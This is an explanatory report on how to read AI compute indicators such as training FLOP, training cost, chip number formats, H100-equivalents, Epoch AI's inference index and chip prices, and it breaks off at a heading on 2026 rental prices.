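# Reading AI compute trends when prices, chips and spending change

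## What compute indicators measure and why their baselines move

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the computing work that goes into building and running a model. Developers build a model by training it, which involves running a neural network over a large body of data on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the network's internal numbers. The amount of arithmetic in training has become a common measure of progress because more of it has tended to produce better models and because outsiders can often estimate it. Forecasters project its growth, and regulators use it to set legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

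Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication or one addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. No chip sustains its theoretical peak speed on real work, because processors have to wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves. Training compute totals are so large that people often count them in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten.

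Price-performance is the computing performance a dollar buys, and a figure for it is meaningful only if its units and prices are stated. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, launched its flagship P100 at $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 at $34,000 in 2022. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the H100 cost six times as much and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That is roughly a hundred times as much computation per chip, partly because of less precise number formats. Analysts now express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity.

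### The main indicators

Public discussion leans on six numbers. Readers judge each against a baseline, meaning some earlier level or expected growth path.

| Indicator | Usual unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | FLOP | Arithmetic in the final run of the biggest model with a public estimate | Experiments, failed runs, undisclosed models |
| Training cost | Dollars per run | Hardware value used up plus energy, or chip-hours at a rental price | Usually staff, data and earlier experiments |
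| Capital spending | Dollars per quarter or year | Purchases of chips, servers, buildings and power equipment | How much computing the money bought, and for what use |
| Chips sold | Chips or H100e per quarter | New capacity that chip designers ship | Who runs the chips, and how hard |
| Rental price | Dollars per chip-hour | The going rate for one chip for one hour | Private contracts, chips that developers own |
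| Price of using a model | Dollars per million tokens (word fragments) | What a customer pays for text in and out | The cost of training the model |

The size of the largest training run is the best known of these indicators, but it is easy to misread. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may exist, because the series leaves out models whose developers disclose too little. The estimates are also rough, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* grades its records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If the frontier grows 5× a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth and a tenfold error about seventeen.

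A final training run also uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they explain how the compute used in a final run can fall while spending on research compute rises. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

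Estimates of training cost vary widely depending on what they count. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) separates the amortised cost (the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus energy) from the cost of buying all the hardware. For GPT-4, the amortised cost was about $40 million and the acquisition cost about $800 million. Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates gives a third figure, on average about twice the amortised cost. The three measures have grown at similar rates, with amortised cost rising 2.4× a year since 2016 and the other two 2.5×. A cost trend is therefore fairly reliable as long as the definition stays the same, but a single dollar figure is not. Cottier and colleagues think their amortised estimates are generally accurate only to within a factor of three or four, or five for models trained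 on Google's own chips.

Growth in chip sales also depends on the unit used. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% in number of chips but doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts industry-wide growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing faster, at 5× a year since 2020. If both rates held, the largest run's share of new capacity would double every year, which can't continue indefinitely.

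Of these indicators, the price of using a model changes fastest and depends most on what is held fixed. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level chosen. In its newsletter of 28 September 2026, Epoch AI reported a fall of 13× year over year.

### Spending times price-performance

An accounting identity connects the money to the arithmetic:

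training FLOP = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the same relation as the first step in a model of how AI capabilities spread. In their model, hardware price-performance determines how many operations a given investment buys, and the quality of the training methods then determines how well an AI model trained with that many operations performs.

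Compute is spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so the growth factors of the two terms also multiply. If spending triples and each dollar buys twice as much, compute grows sixfold. This is harder to see in percentages, because increases of 200% and 100% combine to make an increase of 500%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so it is possible to calculate what share of the growth came from each term.

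The November 2026 dashboard has training compute growing 5× a year and training cost 3.5× a year. Dividing one by the other leaves 5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43× a year for compute per dollar. In base-10 logarithms:

0.699 (compute) = 0.544 (spending) + 0.155 (compute per dollar)

Spending therefore supplies 0.544 / 0.699, or about 78%, of the logarithmic growth, and cheaper computing supplies the other 22%.

This split is less exact than it looks. The 5× figure runs from 2020, while Epoch AI states no period for the 3.5×. The 1.43× is a residual, so it includes any mismatch between those periods, along with changes in utilisation. A direct measurement on the same dashboard is close, with AI chip performance per dollar growing 1.49× a year. But that series starts in 2023, covers all AI chip purchases rather than only those for training, and grew unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly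 doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth has a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. If cost growth is held at 3.5× a year, spending's share of compute growth is about 90% at the low end of that interval and about 70% at the high end. The cost figure may be less reliable than the compute figure. In a chart Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's data, the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive known training run rises about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, which is only about 2× a year. Missing data probably explains some of the gap, because the chart can rise only when someone estimates the cost of a more expensive model. "Most of the growth came from spending" is a safe reading, and 78% is a convenient working value for the share.

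Splitting the growth by physical cause gives a similar answer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI analysis in which larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about 33% and better chips for about 27%. More chips and longer runs, which together make up about 73%, both add chip-hours that a developer has to pay for. The contribution from longer runs may not last. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 and that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, the length beyond which a longer run stops making economic sense. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

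To get from chips to FLOP takes one more conversion. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one hour gives

9.89×10^14 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42×10^18 FLOP

The chip's peak speed comes from a data sheet, but the 40% utilisation is a judgement. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, reported 48% on an older Nvidia chip. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the H800, the version of the H100 made for China, with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. Halving utilisation halves the computation done per hour, which doubles the cost per FLOP.

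At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. It would cost about $10.5 million to $21 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, which are $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

### Four ways a fixed number goes stale

Suppose a law or forecast uses a fixed amount of compute, such as 10^25 FLOP. Over time, that amount can become cheaper to reach, more developers can reach it, the largest training runs can exceed it by a wider margin, and the capabilities of models trained with it can change. These changes have different causes and don't have to happen together.

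The cost of reaching a compute threshold depends on hardware and on chip prices. With performance per dollar growing 1.49× a year, the cost of a fixed number of FLOP falls by about a third annually, so a $20 million run would cost about $9 million two years later. Higher utilisation also lowers the cost. But if the rent on an H100 rises from $2 to $3 an hour, the cost of 10^25 FLOP rises from about $14 million to $21 million on the same hardware. Chip rental prices did rise in 2026, so a compute threshold doesn't necessarily get cheaper to reach every year.

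The number of developers that reach a compute threshold depends on the cost of reaching it and on how many have the budget. Pilz and colleagues use the term "access effect" for falling costs allowing more actors to reach a given level of performance. Counts of models are easier to find than counts of developers, though one company can account for several models. GPT-4, in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. The first above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. In both cases, the count goes from one to thirty in roughly two years, though the second case is partly a forecast.

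How far a fixed compute threshold lies behind the frontier depends mostly on how much the leading developers spend. At 5× growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run increases tenfold relative to any fixed threshold about every seventeen months. Even if rising prices cancelled every improvement in hardware, spending growth of 3.5× a year would still increase that compute 3.5× a year. A threshold can therefore become more expensive to reach and fall further behind the frontier in the same year. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. By its estimates, Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That money pays for serving customers as well as for training. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*,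 calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 such runs every month.

The definition of "frontier" also changes. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. By November 2026, it had narrowed that to the top five, so a series that joins older and newer data compares slightly different groups of models. This probably has little effect on growth rates, since Cottier and colleagues found similar cost growth whether they used the top 3, 5, 10 or 20 models.

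What a fixed amount of compute can do depends on how efficiently the methods use it, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. What a fixed budget can do also depends on hardware prices, so it matters a good deal whether a limit is set in FLOP or in dollars. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200×. They also report that hardware price-performance doubled roughly every two years, or 4× over that period, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, or about 40×. Together these give 160×, close to the observed fall. Over those four years, only the 40× improvement in algorithms would have changed what a FLOP limit allowed, while both improvements would have changed what a dollar limit allowed.

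## How chip generations change the unit of measurement

Prices don't affect a limit set in FLOP, but the amount of work done by one operation varies between chips. Designers have made AI chips faster partly by having them use numbers with fewer bits, so a newer chip does more operations per second, but each operation does less work. A count of operations also leaves out a chip's memory and its links to other chips, which limit many uses of AI more than arithmetic speed does.

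### Number formats

Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, or binary digits. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit number to two or three. An 8-bit format has at most 256 possible values, and a 4-bit format has 16. Epoch AI explains in the notes to its hardware dataset that longer formats take more storage and computation. Developers have moved to shorter formats as new chips supported them.

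Neural networks tolerate the rounding fairly well because each output depends on many numbers, and no single one has to be exact. MLPerf, an industry speed test, generally requires a model running on shortened numbers to keep 99% of its 16-bit accuracy. That condition applies to the results in *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, NVIDIA's page of benchmark scores. Training is more sensitive to rounding than inference (running a finished model), so developers have been slower to use the shortest formats for training.

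Nvidia's specification for the server version of the H100 gives a different peak speed for each format:

| Number format | Dense peak, trillion operations per second | Sparse peak |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 67 | none |
| TF32 (stored in 32 bits, multiplied with 19) | 495 | 989 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The highest speed in the table is 59 times the lowest, and both are for the same chip. The jump after the first row comes from tensor cores, circuits that do only the matrix multiplication that makes up most of a neural network's work. From the second row down, halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

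According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), speed doubled every 2.3 years across 47 AI chips, and switching from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores brought a further tenfold gain. That gain equals more than seven years of progress at the 2.3-year doubling rate. A chart that changes number format partway through will show it as a sudden leap in hardware.

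Number format also explains much of the hundredfold speed gap between the P100 and the H100. The P100 is fastest at 16 bits, where it performs about 18.7 trillion operations per second. The H100's 8-bit speed is 106 times that. When both chips use 16 bits, the H100 is 53 times as fast, and when both use 32 bits, it is about 7 times as fast.

The sparse column needs more caution than the dense one. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero if the developer has set two of every four weights (the model's internal numbers) to zero in a regular pattern. The sparse figure counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Few developers prepare their models this way, so the dense figure is the better guide, but sales material often leads with the sparse one. Halving the sparse figure usually gives the dense one, but not for the GB300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which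 Nvidia rates at 20 quadrillion sparse 4-bit operations per second and 15 quadrillion dense.

Because one chip has several peak speeds, a utilisation figure means little without the peak it was calculated from. An H100 that sustains 396 trillion operations per second in training is running at 40% of its dense 16-bit peak, 20% of its dense 8-bit peak and 10% of its sparse 8-bit peak. Multiplying a utilisation based on one of these peaks by another peak can make an estimate of training compute wrong by a factor of two or four.

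### Total Processing Performance

One way to put different formats on a common scale is to weight each operation by its length. Total Processing Performance does this:

TPP = peak operations per second × bits in the number format

US export controls on chips use the same measure, with speed in trillions of operations per second. For the H100, both of the common formats give the same answer:

16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

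8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

TPP therefore removes the doubling that comes from moving an H100 from 16 bits to 8. It treats an 8-bit operation as worth exactly half a 16-bit one, which works well as long as speed doubles whenever the bits halve. The GB200, the first of the large Blackwell chips, also fits that pattern, with a TPP of 40,000 at 16, 8 or 4 bits. The GB300 doesn't:

8-bit: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000

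4-bit: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

Nvidia increased the GB300's 4-bit speed but left its 8-bit speed unchanged, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2.5 times an H100's when calculated at 8-bit precision and 3.8 times when calculated at 4-bit. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of a P100, which has a TPP of about 300. That implies a TPP of about 60,000 for the GB300, which matches the 4-bit figure.

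The GB300 should therefore be 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 if the 4-bit peak determines speed, and no faster if the 8-bit peak does. The MLPerf results on NVIDIA's page fall within this range. In large rack systems, the GB300 was 1.28 times as fast per chip on the language model DeepSeek R1, 1.26 times on Llama 3.1 405B and 1.19 times on gpt-oss 120B. In eight-chip servers with the related B300 and B200, the newer chip was 1.2 times as fast on DeepSeek R1 and no faster on Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images. Different companies submitted some of these systems with different software, and the newer chips have more memory, so the results don't isolate the effect of 4-bit arithmetic, but they suggest that a 50% gain in TPP can produce a much smaller speedup in practice.

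The choice of unit changes price-performance trends even more. Our World in Data publishes a series that counts only 32-bit operations, while Epoch AI's newer series uses TPP. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs 5.5 times what a P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation. The GB300 does about 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second, compared with the P100's 9.3 trillion, so its gain in 32-bit performance per dollar is only about 1.6×. The gain is 37× in TPP and about 24× when both chips are measured at 16 bits.

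A fixed 32-bit unit means the same thing throughout and also works for chips older than tensor cores. But it misses most of what AI developers have been paying for since 2016. TPP counts that, including 4-bit speed that a developer training at 16 bits can't use. The 24× figure is probably the fairest of the three for the cost of training.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Totals for the world's stock of chips mostly come in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips:

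H100e = number of chips × (dense 8-bit peak / 1,979 trillion)

A hundred thousand GB300s equal about 253,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and one Google TPU v7 equals about 2.3 H100e. In this unit, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million.

The 8-bit peak is only one line of a specification. Nvidia's figures for four of its chips show how loosely the other lines follow it:

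| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 |

The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 and 76% more memory. The two chips therefore count the same in H100e, and Epoch AI's sales data combine them in a single line. IFP, a think tank in Washington, describes the H20 as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export thresholds. It has 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100 but more memory and higher bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory). This makes the H20 poor for training but reasonable for serving long conversations, so a total in H100e probably understates how many users a stock of H20s could serve.

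H100e totals also count the chips companies have sold, so they include old chips that have failed or gone out of service and new ones that are waiting for a building or a power connection.

### The Inference Performance Index

Chips' arithmetic speed has long grown faster than their memory capacity and bandwidth. Epoch AI's 2023 report found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four years, while operations per second doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, memory capacity and bandwidth each grow about 6× in ten years, and arithmetic speed grows about 20×.

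The gap matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights from memory. An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If the chip serves a single user, it does only two operations with each one-byte weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic circuits work at about 0.3% of their peak. Operators get around this by batching, which means reading each weight once and using it for hundreds of users.

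Long conversations limit how much batching can help. The model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has read. Each conversation has its own cache, and the chip must reread much of it for each new token. Frontier models are also too large for one chip, so operators split them across several that constantly exchange results. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) combines these limits in one model of arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrive), and uses it to find the fastest text generation available at a given cost per token.

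AI agents have made the problem more pressing. An agent works in many steps, such as reading files, running code and checking the result, and keeps a growing record of the task in its context. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that such long-context work has grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominates traffic on commercial systems.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index (IPI), an alternative to peak operations for measuring inference. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the calculation. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once under a standard agentic workload,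 where each request has 262,000 tokens of cached context and adds about 1,000 new ones. The score depends on the chip's arithmetic, memory size and speed, the speed of its links to other chips, and support for short number formats. One GB300 equals eight H200s on this index, compared with about 2.5 on peak 8-bit speed.

A rough calculation of memory alone shows how a gap of that size can arise. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and each request needs 10 GB of cache. Eight H200s, the usual number in one server, have 1,128 GB of memory. The weights take 1,000 GB, which leaves room for 12 requests, or 1.5 per chip. Nvidia links 72 GB300s in a rack with 20,736 GB in total, which has room for one copy of the weights and 1,973 requests, or 27 per chip. The GB300 therefore holds about 18 times as many requests per chip. If the weights take half a byte each, the H200s can hold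 62 requests, and the GB300's advantage falls to 3.6 times. These inputs are invented, and Epoch AI's model also accounts for speed, but the example shows that a chip's score depends heavily on which model it serves and the format of its weights.

Epoch AI then applied the index to its sales data for all AI chips sold to date. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. The average unit of 8-bit compute could therefore serve 77% more agentic work at the end of the year than at the start (4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.77).

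The change came mostly from the mix of chips. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak compute, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. A unit of Blackwell peak compute therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as a unit from other chips.

Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth is 4.2× to 5.1×, but this covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped. The index itself is a larger source of uncertainty because it ignores how mature the software is. When Epoch AI tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would not change. If only the GB300 fell short and the H200 performed as predicted, the GB300 would be worth four H200s, still well above 2.5. The direction of the result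 therefore looks more certain than the exact figure of 4.6×.

Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6× growth of the whole stock. The next hardware improvement also looks smaller. Epoch AI estimates from its model that Nvidia's coming VR200 will be equivalent to about 2.2 GB300s.

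Older capacity charts are still accurate as records of peak arithmetic. One from Epoch AI shows total computing capacity, in H100 equivalents (H100e), growing about 3.3× a year since 2022. Such charts mislead when read as a measure of how much AI work the world's chips can do. If the mid-2026 stock of chips is set at 100 on both measures, the stock a year earlier was 38 in 8-bit compute and 22 in agentic capacity. The H100e chart therefore overstates the earlier stock's agentic capacity, relative to the later stock's, by a factor of 1.77.

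That difference can reverse a forecast. In an analysis based on serving the model Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI warned that a compute shortage was probably near if trends continued, particularly for long-context work. If demand for such work grew 4× a year, it would grow faster than a supply growing 2.6× but not one growing 4.6×. The IPI is the wrong correction for training, though, because a training run processes very large batches of text at once and reuses each weight many times, which makes arithmetic a much larger part of what limits it.

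### Joining series when the unit changes

An analyst who switches from H100e to a new unit will usually want to keep the old history. The standard method is to measure both series over the same period and use their ratio to rescale the older one:

joined value = old value × (new series in the overlap / old series in the overlap)

The ratio is the link factor. The analyst should publish it with its date so that readers can undo or redo the join.

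Suppose the old series stands at 10 million H100e in the second quarter of 2025, and the new one shows capacity for 40 million requests. These levels are invented, but the growth rates are Epoch AI's, at 3.3× a year before the overlap, then 2.6× in the old unit and 4.6× in the new one.

| Second quarter of | Old series, million H100e | New series, million requests | Joined in 2025 | Joined in 2026 |
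|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0 | not measured | 12 | 21 |
| 2025 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 71 |
| 2026 | 26 | 184 | 184 | 184 |

The link factor is 4.0 requests per H100e in 2025 and 7.1 in 2026. Capacity grows about 15× over the two years with the earlier link, but about 8.6× with the later one, because the second year is still measured in the old unit. Both joins follow the formula correctly. An analyst with only one quarter of overlap couldn't tell how much the choice of date mattered, so it's worth measuring at least two. If the factor holds steady, the join is safe. If it drifts, as it does here, the earliest possible link is better because it uses the new unit for as much of the series as possible.

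Two data series can be joined only if they overlap. Globaia, a data-visualisation group, used to chart AI progress with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which scores language models. Version 5 of that index re-scored only the newest models, so Globaia could no longer show the period from 2023 and switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. Epoch AI builds overlap into its index by using models that took several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is, which lets it put them all on one scale. It refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so old scores can change by a few points and anyone quoting one needs to give its date.

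With chip data, analysts can often do better than joining an old series to a new one. If they know how many of each chip companies sold in 2023, they can multiply those counts by the new per-chip scores and express the whole history in one unit. This removes the problem of the link date, but it requires applying the index to chips designed for other work.

Neither method accounts for a change in the work itself. Scoring 2023 chips on a 262,000-token agentic request measures how much of today's work they could have done, but their owners mostly used them for shorter exchanges, where memory mattered less. If a GB300 could do the work of three H200s for short chats and eight for agents, its value in H200s would rise from three to eight as customers moved from chats to agents, even though neither chip had changed. A joined series would record that rise as growth in capacity.

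The workload is also still changing. The test data that Quilici and colleagues released include contexts of more than a million tokens, about four times the length that the IPI assumes, and an index based on these data would probably give memory even more weight. Continuing to run the old test alongside the new one would partly address this problem. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the firm's benchmark measures chips on both fixed-length requests and long agentic coding sessions. With both results, an analyst can separate better hardware from a change in use, but only for chips tested both ways.

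## How the price of compute is measured, and what happened to it in 2026

To convert a number of chips into a cost, an analyst needs a price, and the same chip has several prices, which can differ by a factor of two on the same day. The choice of price mattered less while most prices were falling. But in 2026 rents for AI chips rose sharply, so whether compute was getting cheaper depended on which price the analyst used.

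### Five prices for the same chip

The purchase price is what an owner pays for a chip. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so the nearest equivalent for those chips is procurement cost, which is what they pay manufacturing partners to make them. Companies that don't own chips rent them by the hour. A contract rental fixes the price for months or years, and a spot rental is for immediate use. The advertised price is what a provider posts publicly, whether or not anyone pays it.

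| Price | Who pays it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | Companies that buy chips to own | What does it cost to add capacity? |
| Procurement cost | Google and Amazon, for chips they design | What does it cost a chip's designer to add capacity for itself? |
| Contract rental | Developers who can plan ahead | What will a project cost someone without chips? |
| Spot rental | Anyone who needs chips now | What does one more hour cost today? |
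| Advertised rental | New customers with little bargaining power | What would a newcomer be quoted? |

A chip's purchase price also depends on what is sold with it and where. Epoch AI's price for an H100 in 2025, $26,000, covers only the chip module. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* tracks the median asking price of complete eight-chip servers, equivalent to $40,555 per chip for a new H100 server and $30,750 for a refurbished one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a rack of B300s, the server version of the GB300, sells for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, where US export controls restrict sales.

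Most rental business is done under contracts of six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The largest AI laboratories favour four- and five-year deals, often for tens of thousands of chips. One-year contracts respond most to a shortage because they attract both smaller customers and large buyers who have run out of capacity elsewhere.

For on-demand rental, which requires no commitment, the provider sets a fixed hourly price and rarely changes it, so when demand rises the chips sell out before the price moves. Cloud companies use "spot" for cheap capacity that they can take back at short notice, while commodity traders use it for any sale with immediate delivery. The second meaning applies to most of the new price indices for compute.

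Large customers may pay much less than the spot price. *How Large is the AI Circle?*, by the investor Tunguz, compares a spot price of $8.77 an hour for the B200, a Blackwell chip, with figures from SpaceX, which rents chips to other AI developers. SpaceX's share prospectus implied a negotiated price of $5.27, and its later results implied revenue of only $2.44 per chip-hour. SpaceX also rents out older chips, so its figures are not directly comparable with the B200 spot price, but they show how far a quoted price can be from what an owner earns.

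### Epoch AI's purchase-price series

The most complete purchase-price series comes from Epoch AI and covers 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It measures performance in TPP, the unit that weights operations by their bit width. For each quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

This gives an average that weights each chip by the money spent on it. A line fitted to these quarterly averages gives the series' growth rate of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, before the switch to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate, about 40% a year, because it leaves out how steeply the series rose in between.

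Two quarters are enough to show where the growth came from. In the table, 1.00 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip line | Performance per dollar, 2024 Q1 | Share of spending | Performance per dollar, 2025 Q4 | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.31 | 8% | none sold | 0% |
| H100/H200 | 0.89 | 72% | 1.00 | 1% |
| GB200 | not yet on sale | 0% | 1.76 | 26% |
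| GB300 | not yet on sale | 0% | 2.33 | 53% |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 4.19 | 0.3% | 4.38 | 2% |
| TPU v6e (Google) | not yet on sale | 0% | 5.88 | 3% |
| Other | 1.34 | 20% | 2.42 | 15% |

Multiplying each line's score by its spending in billions of dollars, then dividing by total spending, gives the average:

2024 Q1: (0.31 × 1.75 + 0.89 × 16.14 + 4.19 × 0.06 + 1.34 × 4.49) / 22.44 ≈ 0.94

2025 Q4: (1.00 × 0.61 + 1.76 × 15.51 + 2.33 × 32.03 + 4.38 × 1.34 + 5.88 × 1.63 + 2.42 × 9.00) / 60.12 ≈ 2.32

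The average dollar therefore bought about 146% more performance in the later quarter. No single chip line improved nearly that much. The H100/H200 line gained 12% and Trainium2 gained 5%.

Part of even those small gains comes from adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI uses the US consumer price index to convert all spending into late-2025 dollars. It prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 (about $32,500 in late-2025 dollars) and $26,000 in 2025. The price cut alone gives 15% more performance per dollar, and the inflation adjustment raises this to 25%. Almost every other chip, including Trainium2, keeps one price throughout, so Trainium2's entire gain comes from the inflation adjustment.

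The adjustment makes little difference across the full series, and growth without it is 45% a year. The unadjusted rate suits a company that budgets in ordinary dollars, while the adjusted rate shows how the cost of computing has changed relative to consumer prices.

### Matched models and the buying mix

A matched-model index separates price changes from changes in what people buy by comparing only products on sale in both periods. Here it includes the H100/H200 and Trainium2 but excludes the "Other" group, because the chips in that group changed. Performance per dollar in the matched index rises by 12% when weighted by spending in early 2024, and by 7% when weighted by spending in late 2025.

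These two lines accounted for 72% of spending at the start but 3% at the end, so the comparison rests on chips that few companies were still buying. A chained index partly solves this by comparing each quarter with the next and multiplying the changes, which lets the GB200 and GB300 enter once they have been on sale for two quarters. Even so, the chained gain is only about 7% to 9%. On a logarithmic scale, changes within chip lines account for roughly a tenth of the 146%, and a shift in which chips companies bought accounts for the rest.

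A matched-model index never compares an H100 with a GB200, so it leaves out what companies saved by switching to the newer chip. It would have picked up more of the improvement if the H100's price had fallen when Blackwell arrived. To match the GB200's performance per dollar in late 2024, an H100 would have had to drop from $28,000 to about $14,700. In Epoch AI's data, it fell only to $26,000 the following year. Buyers switched instead, and quarterly spending on the H100 and H200 fell from about $20 billion to $0.6 billion in a year. One way to include the saving is a hedonic index, which uses regression to put a price on measured quality.

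The small changes within each line also reflect how Epoch AI records prices. It gives most chips one representative price, so it would miss a later discount or increase. List prices can change a lot. The New Indian Express reports that the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, rose from about $8,565 at launch in March 2025 to $16,000 on Nvidia's US marketplace by late 2026. That chip isn't in Epoch AI's series, but a series with fixed prices would have missed the increase.

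A change in the mix of chips sold can raise or lower the average for reasons unrelated to technology. The H20, the weakened chip Nvidia designed for China, accounted for 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025 and had a score of 0.32. Leaving it out raises that quarter's average from 1.60 to 1.75. The average later rose partly because the H20, which was poor value for money, had almost stopped selling.

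Google's and Amazon's chips, by contrast, raise the average performance per dollar. Epoch AI prices them near procurement cost, while Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin. In late 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 5% of spending but 11% of the performance bought. If Google had sold the v6e to outsiders at twice its procurement cost, the chip's performance-per-dollar score would have been 2.94 instead of 5.88. A company that moves spending from Nvidia to its own chips saves money, but some of the saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin rather than from better hardware. A laboratory that rents the v6e from Google's cloud pays Google's margin instead.

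This matters more as Google's chips become more common. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, but the series doesn't yet include those sales. Once it does, it will need two prices for the same chip, one for Google and one for other buyers.

The mix effect also has a limit. Blackwell chips made up 47% of spending in early 2025 and 79% by the end of the year. With most of the switch to Blackwell complete, average performance per dollar rose by only 2% or 3% in the final quarter. Another jump would require a new generation of chips or a much larger shift to in-house designs.

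### How much rents rose

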